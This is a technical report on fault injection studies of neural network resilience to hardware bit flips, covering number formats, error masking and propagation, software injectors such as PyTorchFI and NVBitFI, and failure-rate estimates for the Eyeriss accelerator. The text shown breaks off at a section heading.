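# Fault injection studies of neural network resilience to bit flips

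## What a bit flip does to a number, and how its effect on a network is classified

In fault injection, engineers introduce an error into a system on purpose and measure the result. In research on neural networks, the error is usually a *bit flip*, a stored or computed binary digit that changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A chip holds every number in a network as a short row of these digits, and a particle strike, a worn transistor or too low a supply voltage can change one of them. Some flips crash the program, many have no effect, and others lead to *silent data corruption* (SDC), a wrong result with no crash or error signal. Since about 2017, researchers have injected flips into image classifiers, driving software, training runs and language models to find out which flips do harm and how often.

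Each study starts with a *fault model*, a stated assumption about which bits flip, where, when and how often. The researchers then carry out an *injection campaign*, a set of runs that each have a chosen or randomly drawn fault, and compare these runs with a fault-free *golden run*.

Such errors also occur in production. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training its language model Llama 3 to SDC, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Google estimated in *Gemini* (2023) that an SDC event would affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two. For a later generation, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google re-ran about 0.25% of training steps on suspicion of SDC and that 6% of those re-runs revealed actual hardware corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700.

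### Where the numbers sit

A neural network consists of layers, and most of the work in a layer is multiplication and addition. Each output is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, followed by a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training sets the *weights* w and the offset b, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. The inputs x and outputs y are *activations*, which the network computes again for every picture or sentence. Training also involves a third group of numbers, the *gradients*. Each weight has a gradient, which indicates which way and how strongly to adjust it.

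The chip keeps all of these in its main memory between uses. In Llama 3's training, each graphics processor (GPU) held its share of the weights, gradients and activations in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. To compute with a number, the chip copies it into small on-chip buffers and from there into a *MAC unit*, the circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) describes the same arrangement in chips built for running trained networks, which have main memory, a shared buffer, and an array of small processing engines, each with a MAC unit and often its own buffers.

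Where a bit flips determines how long the error lasts and how far it spreads. A wrong weight in memory stays wrong for every input until something overwrites it. A wrong value in a buffer can enter many calculations because buffers hold values for reuse, whereas a flip in a latch inside the arithmetic circuit affects only the operation under way. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-PRISM* that during training, the program discards an activation after using it, but an error in a weight's gradient goes into the weight and stays there.

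### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

A *transient fault*, or soft error, is a one-off flip that leaves the hardware undamaged. The usual cause is a high-energy particle, and rewriting the correct value removes the error. A *permanent fault* is a lasting defect, such as a circuit node stuck at 0 or 1. An *intermittent fault* is also a lasting defect, but it produces errors only under some inputs, voltages or temperatures.

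Tyagi and colleagues trace lasting defects to flaws that factory tests miss, weak structures that fail early in service, and wear. They also explain why a defect may cause errors only some of the time. A partly degraded transistor or wire slows a signal down. The signal still arrives in time at a moderate clock speed, but at a higher speed or a lower voltage it arrives too late, and the circuit stores the wrong bit.

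Lasting defects appear to be the larger problem in data centres. Meta (2025) puts SDC at about one fault per thousand devices, against one per million for the soft errors that designers used to worry about. Meta gives no time period for either figure, so they measure how many devices are affected rather than how often errors occur. Its post also uses "transient" for load-dependent faults that this report calls intermittent. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) likewise attributes most SDC in large training runs to latent defects that act only under certain conditions or after enough stress. Most early injection studies nevertheless assumed transient faults, which suits cars and spacecraft better than data centres.

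### What error-correcting memory leaves uncorrected

The main defence against bit flips in memory is an *error-correcting code* (ECC), a few extra bits that the hardware stores with each word of data. The common variant can repair one flipped bit per word and detect, but not repair, two. According to the AI company Adept, the hardware raises a fault when two bits flip, and the program halts. NVIDIA's A100 and H100 data-centre GPUs limit the damage to the application that encounters the error, so other work on the chip continues.

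The fault that software studies can inject most easily, one flipped bit in one stored weight, is also the fault that error-correcting code (ECC) memory repairs. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), who inject such faults themselves, concede in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* that such experiments are relevant only if the memory is unprotected. They have in mind low-cost embedded devices, where ECC may require too much extra circuitry and power.

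Three or more flips in one word can also defeat the common code, since the pattern may look like a single error in another position, and the hardware then "repairs" the wrong bit. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reports beam tests of GPU memory, in which a particle beam strikes a running chip. The multi-bit errors clustered according to the memory's physical structure, and codes designed around those clusters cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with the common code. Ruospo and colleagues' claim that ECC is "simply not effective" against multiple errors is therefore too strong as a general statement.

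ECC in memory can't catch an error in the calculation itself. If the MAC unit produces a wrong sum, the memory stores it with matching check bits, and ECC detects no error. While investigating a corruption in one of its programs, Adept found no crashes and nothing unusual in the ECC counters, so its engineers concluded that the hardware had miscalculated. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, with ECC on its caches and memory, and fixed one node at a time at 0 or 1. They still collected about 25,000 cases of SDC. Where the corruption took the form of flipped bits, fewer than 40% of the wrong values had just one bit flipped, so the single flip is a simplification for faults in logic as well.

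### One flip in five number formats

How much a flip changes a number depends on the format. A floating-point number has a sign bit s, an *exponent* field that sets its scale and a *mantissa* field that holds its digits. With E and M for the two fields read as whole numbers, and m for the number of mantissa bits, an ordinary value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2ᵐ)

The bias is a constant of the format that makes negative powers possible. In FP16, a 16-bit format with a bias of 15, the number 0.5, or 2⁻¹, has an exponent field of 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of that field changes it to 11110, or 30, so the number becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit instead changes 0.5 to about 0.50049.

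The table repeats the exercise for three other floating-point formats. FP32 is the traditional 32-bit format, and BF16 is a 16-bit format with as many exponent bits as FP32 but a much shorter mantissa. E4M3 is an 8-bit (FP8) format with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

| Format | Exponent / mantissa bits | Exponent field of 0.5 | 0.5 after a flip of the top exponent bit | Change from a flip of the lowest mantissa bit |
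|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 / 23 | 01111110 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000006 |
| BF16 | 8 / 7 | 01111110 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.004 |
| FP16 | 5 / 10 | 01110 | 32,768 | 0.0005 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 / 3 | 0110 | 128 | 0.06 |

INT8 has no exponent. It stores a whole number from −128 to 127, which a separate scale factor converts to a real value. Flipping the sign bit causes the largest error because it changes the stored number by 128, about the largest magnitude the scale allows. If the scale runs from −1 to 1, then 0.5 is stored as 64, and the flip changes it to −64, or about −0.5. That is a serious error for one weight, but the result is still within the range of the other weights.

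In the floating-point formats, the danger comes from the top exponent bit, which is 0 in any number smaller than 2 in magnitude. The exponent field of such a number is no greater than the bias, which in binary is a 0 followed by 1s. The weights of trained networks are mostly well below 1, so for nearly all of them a flip changes this bit from 0 to 1 and multiplies the weight by a fixed factor: 256 in E4M3, 65,536 in FP16, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in BF16 and FP32. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 5, 1,300 or 7 × 10³⁶, respectively. For numbers between 1 and 2, the flip in FP16, BF16 or FP32 fills the exponent field with 1s, the pattern that these formats reserve for infinity and "not a number" (NaN).

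A flip that shrinks a number does far less damage than one that enlarges it. In FP16, the top exponent bit of 4 is 1, and flipping it to 0 leaves 0.00006, so the network in effect loses one term from a sum of hundreds. Most of the lower exponent bits of 0.5 are also 1, and flipping any of those 1s shrinks the number towards zero.

Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. Li and colleagues found that in floating-point networks, only flips in the high-order exponent bits were likely to cause SDC, and that flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0. They also found that a flip in FP16 was less harmful on average than one in FP32, whose wider exponent allows larger changes in value. Ruospo and colleagues tested a small digit classifier and an object detector in FP32, and every harmful fault was in an exponent bit. Software campaigns usually give every bit the same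 chance of flipping. But when Tung and colleagues injected faults into the logic of a GPU, the exponent bits were the least likely to change, which they attributed to the exponent circuits being simpler than those for the mantissa. A campaign with uniform flips would then overstate how often a faulty circuit causes the most harmful flips.

### How a wrong value spreads or disappears

Suppose a bit flip changes an FP16 weight from 0.5 to 32,768. If the chip multiplies this weight by an activation of 0, which is common, the product is still 0 and the error disappears for that input. If the activation is 0.2, the product is 6,553.6 instead of 0.1. If the other products in the sum add up to 0.3, the total is 6,553.9 instead of 0.4.

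The total then goes through the activation function. Image classifiers usually use *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so 6,553.9 passes through. Had the weight been −0.5, the flip would have produced a total of about −6,553, which ReLU would have turned into 0. Since the correct total was 0.2, the error would have shrunk from thousands to 0.2. If the correct total had also been negative, ReLU would have output 0 with or without the flip, and the fault would have had no effect.

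*Max-pooling*, a step that reduces the amount of data in many image networks, keeps the largest value in each small window and drops the rest. In a window of 0.4, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, an error that changes the 0.4 to 0 or 0.7 doesn't affect the result, because 0.9 is still the largest value. If an error changes the 0.4 to 6,553.9, max-pooling passes on that value instead of 0.9.

ReLU and pooling thus often remove small errors and negative ones. Li and colleagues found that in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, running in FP16, the two together masked an average of 84.36% of arithmetic faults before the last layer. Large positive errors get through, and an upward exponent flip in a positive weight produces this kind of error.

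*Normalization* layers instead rescale each value according to the values around it. Li and colleagues injected faults in the first layer of four classifiers and measured the distance between the resulting activations and those of the golden run. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, which normalize early, the distance fell sharply between the first layer and the second. In the two networks without normalization, it stayed roughly flat. The four networks also differ in other ways, but the drop occurs where the normalization is, so normalization is very likely the cause.

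Normalization limits the size of an error but also distorts the correct values. The form common in language models subtracts the average of a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. If one of 1,024 activations is enormous, it comes out as about 32, however large it was. The other 1,023 all come out close to −0.03 because the outlier inflates the standard deviation, and this almost eliminates the differences between them that carried the information.

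A fault can also spread across a layer's outputs. A *convolutional* layer, the main type in image networks, slides one small set of weights across the whole picture, so a single wrong weight can disturb a whole output map, and a pooling window may then contain no correct values. A single wrong activation disturbs only the outputs whose windows cover it. In a *fully connected* layer, every output depends on every input, so one wrong activation can affect every output. Infinities are worse still, because zero times infinity is NaN. Even a zero activation then no longer masks the error, and any sum that contains a NaN is itself NaN. Meta describes such values spreading from one accelerator through a training cluster until the whole job stops.

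A classifier's last step is to compute a score for each class and pick the highest, so many errors change the scores without changing the choice. If the correct class leads by 5, an error that moves each score by less than 2.5 cannot change the choice. In AlexNet, Li and colleagues found that only 5.5% of the errors that reached the last layer altered the final ranking. The size of the wrong values mattered more than how many there were.

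### Masked, tolerable, critical, crash

Most outcomes that researchers report fall into four classes. A fault is *masked* if the measured outcome is the same as in the golden run. It is *tolerable* if the outcome differs by less than a limit that the study sets. It is *critical* if the difference exceeds that limit and nothing signals an error. Studies of classifiers generally count this class as SDC. A *crash* is a run that halts, hangs or ends in a reported error. Crashes delay work, but the operator knows about them.

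Studies use different names and thresholds for their fault categories. Ruospo and colleagues divide faults into masked, safe and unsafe, and count a fault as unsafe if the top class changes or its confidence moves by more than 5%. Tung and colleagues have no category for tolerable errors. They record a silent data corruption (SDC) if the program finishes without a hardware error but even one bit of its output differs.

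The same fault can be classified differently depending on the definition used. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "truck" with a confidence of 0.80, and a bit flip lowers the confidence to 0.65 without changing the top class. This fault is tolerable under the strictest definition that Li and colleagues use, which requires a change in the top class. It is unsafe under the 5% limit of Ruospo and colleagues, and it is an SDC under a bit-by-bit comparison. Li and colleagues also report looser definitions based on confidence, and the fault is an SDC under their 10% limit but not under their 20% limit.

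Each of these definitions can be appropriate, depending on how the output is used. The lost 15 points make no difference if the downstream software reads only the label, but a car that brakes only for objects with a confidence above 0.70 will not brake for the truck. Training runs have no single label to compare, so they need a different threshold. Because repeated fault-free runs differed by up to 1% in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, Tyagi and colleagues counted only larger changes as an effect of the fault.

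Percentages from different campaigns can also have different denominators. Li and colleagues count only faults that reach a part of the machine's state visible to the program. Tung and colleagues first removed the fault sites that their test programs could not reach, which in one typical case cut 6,925 candidates to 1,507. The share of masked faults would have been far higher if they had kept the rest. Ruospo and colleagues list two faults for each bit of each weight, one stuck at 0 and one stuck at 1. One of the two always matches the bit already there, so half of their possible faults change nothing. A bit flip always changes the weight, so a campaign of flips on the same network should yield about twice the rate of harmful outcomes.

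The choice of test inputs also affects the results, because whether a fault is masked depends on the network's activations. A fault that is masked on every test input may still change the output on another. Ruospo and colleagues tested their object detector on only seven images so that they could run more injections. One image, a crowded scene with several overlapping horses, produced clearly more unsafe outcomes than the others, especially for faults in the first layer. In one faulty run, the detector reported a single sheep instead of the horses.

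## Three software injectors: TensorFI, PyTorchFI and NVBitFI

Nobody can aim a particle beam at one particular bit, so most injection campaigns use software to change a value while the network runs. Later studies have built on three such tools. TensorFI and PyTorchFI work inside TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common frameworks for programming neural networks, while NVBitFI works at a lower level, on the machine instructions of an NVIDIA GPU.

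To compare the three injectors, suppose the third convolutional layer of an image classifier produces an output value of 0.5 in FP32, and the experimenter wants to flip its top exponent bit (bit 30, counting from 0). The flip changes the value to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

### TensorFI: a second copy of the graph

TensorFlow 1 represents a network as a graph of operators, such as convolution and addition. Users cannot change the graph once they have built it, and the operators run as compiled code. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) therefore builds a second graph beside the first. Each operator in the copy repeats the original calculation in Python and can corrupt its own result before passing it on. The program uses the original graph for the golden run and the copy for the faulty one.

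To set up the planned fault in TensorFI, the user specifies convolution as the target in a configuration file and selects a single bit flip in one element. The file can also make TensorFI skip the first few convolutions. It has no setting for the bit position, which TensorFI chooses at random, so the chance of flipping bit 30 is about 1 in 32. A fixed random seed makes the choice repeatable.

The Python copy is slow. On average, 50 predictions took 0.59 seconds in the original program, 1.06 seconds with the copy installed but idle, and 78.66 seconds with one flip per run. Chen and colleagues give the average overhead as 1.5 times for installing the copy and a further 77.3 times for injecting. The first figure looks too low, because they list 1.5 times for their recurrent network when their timings for it (0.097 and 2.39 seconds) imply about 24 times. Correcting that entry would raise the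 average to roughly 3.6. With either average, injection accounts for most of the slowdown. A campaign of 10,000 faults usually took three to four hours, and just under 16 hours for the slowest networks.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the tool on 11 networks, most of them small digit classifiers. In one of these, a flip in the operator that picks the highest score changed the answer nearly every time, while flips in matrix multiplication rarely did. A recurrent classifier failed in under 1% of runs with a single fault but in about 38% when every type of operator received one. Random replacement values did less harm than bit flips, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small numbers their random generator produces. The comparison therefore depends on the generator's range and doesn't show that random errors are milder in general.

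TensorFI doesn't inject faults into weights, and it works only on trained networks during inference. According to *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020), which presents a competing tool, TensorFI also replaces every operator in the graph, regardless of where the fault will be injected, so an unsupported operator can stop the experiment.

TensorFlow 2 made the design obsolete because it executes operations immediately and by default builds no graph to copy. *Fault Injection for TensorFlow Applications* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a replacement, TensorFI 2, which runs the model up to the chosen layer, corrupts that layer's output and feeds the result into the remaining layers. It can also change stored weights before a run, and the user can specify which bit to flip. For similar faults, it was more than twice as fast as the first version.

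### PyTorchFI: a function that runs when a layer finishes

PyTorch lets users attach a function called a *hook* to a layer, and calls it with the layer's output when the layer finishes. Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *PyTorchFI* (2020), chose hooks over inserting an extra layer after every convolution, which would have meant rewriting each model, and over editing PyTorch's own code, which would have required separate versions for different processors. The injector *MRFI* (2023) uses hooks for much the same reason.

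In simplified form, a hook-based injection of the planned fault looks like this:

```
golden = model(picture)                  # fault-free run

layer    = third convolution
position = (picture 0, map 17, row 5, column 9)
bit      = 30

function corrupt(output):
    output[position] = flip(output[position], bit)
    return output

hook   = attach corrupt to layer
faulty = model(picture)                  # corrupt runs when the layer finishes
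remove hook                              # later runs are fault-free again

critical = top_class(faulty) != top_class(golden)
```

The `flip` function reads the number's 32 bits as an integer, inverts the chosen bit and reads the result as a floating-point number again. For an activation, removing the hook restores the correct value. For a weight, the program saves the original value, overwrites it before the run and restores it afterwards. If it doesn't restore the weight, faults accumulate from run to run.

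PyTorchFI lets the user specify the layer, position and bit, so the same fault can be repeated. It also adds little run time. In tests of 19 networks on a CPU and a GPU, runs with and without a fault differed by less than 10 milliseconds, though for a network that finishes in 20 milliseconds that could still mean a slowdown of nearly 50%. This speed allows campaigns that would be impractical with TensorFI. Mahmoud and colleagues injected more than 107 million single flips into six INT8 image classifiers. At TensorFI's average of about 1.6 seconds per faulty prediction, the same number of injections would take one machine over five years.

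A little under 1% of those flips changed the top class. Mahmoud and colleagues used only images that the fault-free network had classified correctly, so the figure excludes flips that changed an already wrong answer. AlexNet and the more accurate ShuffleNet were about equally vulnerable.

Their other demonstrations are more illustrative than conclusive. They put a random FP32 value into every layer of an object detector, a much harsher fault than one flipped bit, and the detector reported many objects that weren't there. They also trained an AlexNet to resist deliberately manipulated inputs. Its first two layers were up to four times less vulnerable to faults, but its accuracy was about 3% lower. They then trained two copies of an 18-layer classifier, one of them with random values injected during training. In 24 million later injections, that copy had 7,701 misclassifications, compared with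 10,543 for the other, and its accuracy was 95.34% rather than 95.50%. They trained only one model of each kind, so part of that difference may be due to chance.

### NVBitFI: rewriting GPU instructions

A GPU runs a convolution as one or more *kernels*, small programs that many threads execute in parallel. *NVBitFI* (2021) describes a tool that inserts instructions into these kernels while the program runs. The tool needs no source code, so it also works on NVIDIA's precompiled libraries.

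The tool works in two passes, as *MPGemmFI* (2023) explains. A profiling run records the instructions that could receive a fault. In a second run, the inserted code waits until one of those instructions has written its result to a register, then changes that register. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) lists four kinds of change for transient faults: one flipped bit, two adjacent flipped bits, a random value and zero.

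At this level there are no layers or feature maps. To inject the planned fault, the experimenter would have to find the kernel that performs the third convolution, the thread that computes the 0.5 and the instruction that writes the finished sum, then flip bit 30 of the result. A standard campaign instead picks an executed instruction at random and corrupts its result, which may be a partial sum or a memory address. A wrong address can make the program read the wrong data or crash, neither of which happens when a hook changes a layer's output.

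NVBitFI runs the program on a real GPU and limits its overhead by modifying only the kernels it needs to. Faults are harder to repeat than with PyTorchFI because NVBitFI identifies an instruction by its position in the execution. If a library update changes the kernels, the same recorded position may refer to a different calculation.

| Place of the fault | TensorFI 1 | TensorFI 2 | PyTorchFI | NVBitFI |
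|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weight | no | yes | yes | only the copy that an instruction loads |
| Finished output of a convolution | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the user can find the instruction |
| Partial sum inside a convolution | no | no | no | yes |
| Memory address or loop counter | no | no | no | yes |
| Control logic, scheduler, most on-chip buffers | no | no | no | no |

Researchers can imitate some of the faults in the last row by corrupting several values at once. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) extended NVBitFI to change the result of one instruction in every thread of a *warp*, a group of threads that execute together. Permanent faults are harder to imitate because a broken circuit affects only the instructions that pass through it, while NVBitFI's built-in mode corrupts every use of one type of instruction.

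Writing an error straight into a register also skips the stage where the hardware might have masked it. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which injects errors in a similar way, acknowledges this and leaves out caches, memory and register files on the grounds that ECC protects them. The resulting percentages are therefore not failure rates for a chip, and separate tests are needed to show whether they even predict the pattern of real hardware errors.

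### BinFI: a binary search for critical bits

Random injection estimates how often faults do harm, but it can miss many of the individual bits responsible. Flipping every bit in turn finds them all, but it is extremely slow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) estimated in *BinFI* that an exhaustive test of one operator in the image classifier VGG16, on a single picture, would take more than 276,525 hours, or over 31 years.

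BinFI, which they built on TensorFI, saves most of this work by assuming that a larger error at the fault site causes an error at least as large at the output. If EP(x) is the change in output that results from a change x in one value, the assumption is

|EP(x)| ≥ |EP(y)| whenever x > y ≫ 0 or x < y ≪ 0

A *monotonic* function only ever rises or only ever falls. Most operations in image classifiers are monotonic, including convolution, ReLU and max-pooling. If the monotonicity assumption holds, each value has a boundary bit, with flips critical at or above it and harmless below it.

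BinFI's evaluation used a 32-bit fixed-point format with one sign bit, 21 integer bits and 10 fraction bits. In this format, the value 5 has 29 bits that are 0, leaving the sign aside, and flipping one of them adds a power of two. If the network's answer changes once the error reaches 50, BinFI can find which of these bits are critical with four injections instead of 29. It first flips the middle one, which adds 64 and changes the answer, so every higher 0 must be critical too. It then tries lower bits, which add 0.125, 8 and 32, without changing the answer, so the boundary lies between the bits that add 32 and 64. BinFI runs a second search over the bits that are 1, because flipping those makes a positive number smaller.

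Chen and colleagues compared BinFI with exhaustive injection on two steering networks and two image classifiers. BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits, and 99.63% of the bits it flagged were critical. It took about 20% of the computation that exhaustive injection required. For VGG16, they could check only the first 100 of more than three million values in an operator's output.

The assumption fails where an error can partly cancel itself. A *residual block* adds a layer's input back to its output, so one fault travels along two paths. Chen and colleagues give the example

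EP(x) = 100 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

An error of 1 changes the output by −1, but an error of 1.01 changes it by only −0.01. A search that found the larger error harmless could wrongly classify the smaller one as harmless too. Local response normalization, which AlexNet uses, is another exception, because it divides each value by a quantity that grows with the value itself. The BinFI experiments used AlexNet without it. The activation function Swish isn't monotonic either. Many language models use a variant of Swish, along with normalization that depends on the current activations, so BinFI may not be as accurate on them as it is on image classifiers.

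The boundary is also specific to one value and one input. *TreeFI* (2026) flipped each of two bit positions 65,536 times in activations of a small image classifier, and found that the effect of flipping the same bit on accuracy depended on the activation's value before the flip. BinFI accounts for this by searching each value separately, but a new image produces new activations, so the search has to be repeated. BinFI's evaluation used ten inputs per network.

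### LLTFI: injection in compiler code

LLTFI injects faults at a level between the framework and the machine. It takes a model in ONNX, a format for exchanging networks between frameworks, and converts it in two steps into LLVM IR, the intermediate code from which a compiler produces machine instructions. *LCFI* (2020) describes the method of LLFI, LLTFI's predecessor, which inserts calls to injection functions into this code, runs the program once for a baseline and then runs it again with a fault. At this level a convolution consists of individual multiplications and additions, so the planned fault becomes a flip in the result of the last addition. LLTFI can also corrupt a partial sum, which PyTorchFI can't reach. But LLVM IR doesn't correspond exactly to the instructions and registers of the finished program.

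LLTFI can be difficult to run. *Machine Learning in Space* (2024) describes an attempt to test a cloud-detection network by following LLTFI's guidelines. The first conversion worked only with a newer converter than the one LLTFI's developers had linked to, and the researchers found no solution to a problem with the second conversion.

### Which tools are still usable in 2026

TensorFI 1 is outdated. It depends on TensorFlow 1 and, according to Mahmoud and colleagues, on Python 2, which lost official support in January 2020. Its successor, TensorFI 2, does not depend on TensorFlow 1, but it is unclear whether anyone still maintains TensorFI 2 or LLTFI.

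The PyTorchFI package was still available for download in May 2026, but it may not be actively maintained, and its developers originally tested it only on PyTorch 1.0 to 1.4. The method is less dated than the package, since hooks remain a standard PyTorch feature. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) extended PyTorchFI with tools for large campaigns, including a monitor for infinities and NaNs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduced LLMFI, a PyTorch-based injector for language models.

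NVBitFI is still in use but has not kept up with NVIDIA's drivers. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) adapted it for language models. In September 2026, *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reported that NVBitFI's precompiled core supports drivers only up to the 575 series and that injection failed on a 580-series driver. The researchers wrote a small replacement with NVBit, the NVIDIA library that NVBitFI is built on. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also used NVBit directly, because it needed errors that recur during training and the existing tools mainly inject single transient faults or permanent register faults.

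All the NVBit-based tools run only on NVIDIA hardware. *BitIR* (2026) defines each fault in a representation that GPUs from different vendors share, so researchers can inject the same fault on each and compare the outcomes.

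## Faults inside the accelerator: the 2017 inference study and systolic arrays

PyTorch hooks and rewritten GPU instructions can't inject faults into the latches and buffers of a chip built only for neural networks. Testing these parts normally requires the chip's circuit description, which Li and colleagues did not have in 2017. They modified Tiny-CNN, a small neural network simulator, and matched each line of its code to the hardware that would execute it. Corrupting a variable in the right line then simulates a bit flip in a particular latch or buffer.

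The 2017 study's fault model covers one-off flips in the *datapath*, meaning the latches around each multiplier and adder, and in the buffers that hold numbers for reuse. It excludes control circuits, main memory and the logic gates between latches. The researchers injected 3,000 random flips into each latch and each type of buffer, one flip per run.

### Four networks and six number formats

Three of the four networks, AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AlexNet and CaffeNet are nearly identical, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers each. NiN has twelve convolutional layers and no fully connected ones. ConvNet is a much smaller five-layer network that sorts tiny images into ten classes.

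Li and colleagues mainly count a silent data corruption (SDC) when the top class changes. Two of their other definitions are based on confidence, and the fourth requires the new top class to lie outside the fault-free run's top five. The four definitions gave almost the same rates for the ImageNet networks, because an error that changes the top class among 1,000 usually replaces it with one that had ranked far lower. The rates differed widely for ConvNet, which has only ten classes, so the new top class is often among the original top five, and confidence shifts easily.

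The study compares FP64, FP32 and FP16 with three *fixed-point* formats, which have a set number of integer and fraction bits and clip any value that is too large. In AlexNet, a datapath flip changed the top class in 7.19% of runs with the 32-bit fixed-point format that has 21 integer bits and 10 fraction bits. The rate was 0.38% with FP32 and about 0.03% with the 32-bit fixed-point format that has 5 integer bits and 26 fraction bits.

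Li and colleagues attribute these differences to the range of values that each format allows. In CaffeNet, flipping bit 30 (counting from 0) caused an SDC 26.65% of the time in the format with 21 integer bits and 0.22% of the time in the format with 5. That bit represents about a million in the first format and 16 in the second.

Range can't fully explain the difference, since FP32 reaches 10³⁸ and still did far better than the format with 21 integer bits. The share of bits that can cause large errors probably matters more. In the 21-integer-bit format, 15 of the 32 bits, including the sign bit, change a value by 128 or more when flipped. A small FP32 number usually has only one such bit, the top exponent bit.

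The narrow formats can also clip correct values, and SDC rates don't measure the resulting loss of accuracy. AlexNet's correct first-layer values run from about −692 to 663, but a format with 5 integer bits clips everything beyond ±32. The golden run uses the same format as the faulty run, so a low SDC probability doesn't mean that the network still classifies well.

### Why normalization protects the early layers

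In AlexNet and CaffeNet, bit flips in the first two layers rarely caused silent data corruption, while flips in later layers caused it more often. The fully connected layers at the end were more vulnerable because an error there spreads to every output at once and directly affects the class scores. The rate was roughly the same across all of NiN's layers and across ConvNet's convolutional layers.

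The first two layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet include *local response normalization*. It divides each activation a by a term that grows with the squares of the activations at the same position in neighbouring maps:

b = a / (k + α Σa²)^β

In the original AlexNet design, k is 2, α is 0.0001, β is 0.75 and the sum covers up to five maps, including the activation's own. If the neighbours are 0, a correct activation of 50 becomes about 27. If a flip raises that activation to 32,768, the divisor is about 5,900 and the result is only 5.5, ignoring overflow. Li and colleagues describe this as averaging the wrong value with correct neighbours, but the formula divides rather than averages, and for very large errors the divisor grows faster than the error. Neighbouring activations are divided by about the same number, so the network loses some information at one position instead of passing on a huge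 value.

Later layers have no such step, and their normal values are smaller. AlexNet's last layer produces values between about −6 and 16, so an error of 100 stands out there, though it would be unremarkable in the first layer.

### From SDC probability to a failure rate

A probability per flip says nothing about how often flips happen. To estimate that, Li and colleagues calculated failures in time (FIT), the expected number of failures per billion hours:

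FIT = Σ over components (raw fault rate per bit × number of bits × SDC probability)

The 2017 study applied the formula to Eyeriss, a research accelerator whose design is public. Each of its processing engines has small buffers for weights, inputs and partial sums, and all the engines share a large global buffer. The original chip used a 65-nanometre process, so the study scaled its dimensions to 16 nanometres. It used a raw fault rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, extrapolated from published measurements.

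The global buffer holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits. At 20.49 flips per megabit per billion hours, particles should flip a bit in it 20.49 × 6.125 = 125.5 times per billion hours. In the ConvNet injections, 69.7% of flips in the buffer changed the top class, which gives 125.5 × 0.697 = 87.5 failures per billion hours (FIT).

The table gives the rates for all components, in the 16-bit fixed-point format that Eyeriss uses. The totals are sums of the published values.

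| Network | Global buffer | Weight buffers | Input registers | Partial-sum registers | Datapath | Total FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 87.47 | 62.74 | 3.57 | 2.82 | 0.84 | 157.4 |
| AlexNet | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.2 |
| CaffeNet | 0.09 | 2.71 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 2.8 |
| NiN | 0.04 | 3.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.004 | 3.9 |

ConvNet's global buffer has about 104 times the FIT rate of its datapath, and NiN's weight buffers have nearly 1,000 times the rate of NiN's datapath.

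The effect of a bit flip depends partly on how often the chip reuses the corrupted value. AlexNet's first layer applies each weight at 55 × 55 positions, so it contributes to 3,025 sums per image. A flip in a latch during one multiplication corrupts one of those sums, while a flip in a buffer that holds the weight corrupts every sum for which the chip still reads that copy. Eyeriss reuses a partial sum only in the next addition, so an error there has less chance to spread.

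Buffers also hold far more bits than latches do. In AlexNet, the weight buffers have 500 times the FIT rate of the partial-sum registers because they contain about nine times as many bits and a flip in them is about fifty times as likely to change the answer.

### The limit of 10 FIT

Li and colleagues take a limit of 10 FIT, or one failure per 100 million hours, from ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. The limit applies to a car's entire processor chip, of which the accelerator is only a part. They conclude that Eyeriss without protection can exceed the limit "by orders of magnitude", but in their data only ConvNet exceeds it, by a factor of about 16. The other three networks stay below it, although each would use roughly a third of the whole chip's limit.

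The ConvNet figure is also doubtful. The sign and integer bits make up 6 of the format's 16 bits, so flips in them could account for at most 37.5% of all flips. A figure of 69.7% would require about half of the fraction-bit flips to change the answer too, though none of them alters a value by more than 0.5. The formula also treats the whole buffer as full of data in use, but a network for tiny pictures is unlikely to fill 784 kilobytes.

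An inconsistency in the scaling could raise the other totals. Li and colleagues list 1,344 engines for the 16-nanometre chip, but their rates for the small buffers are consistent with only 168. With 1,344 engines, the weight buffers alone would exceed the limit in all three ImageNet networks, at 22 to 31 FIT. However, the chip would then hold about 80 times as much weight memory as the original, though they assume the newer process fits only eight times as much into the same area. The published rates are therefore more plausible than the engine count.

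### A range detector and hardened latches

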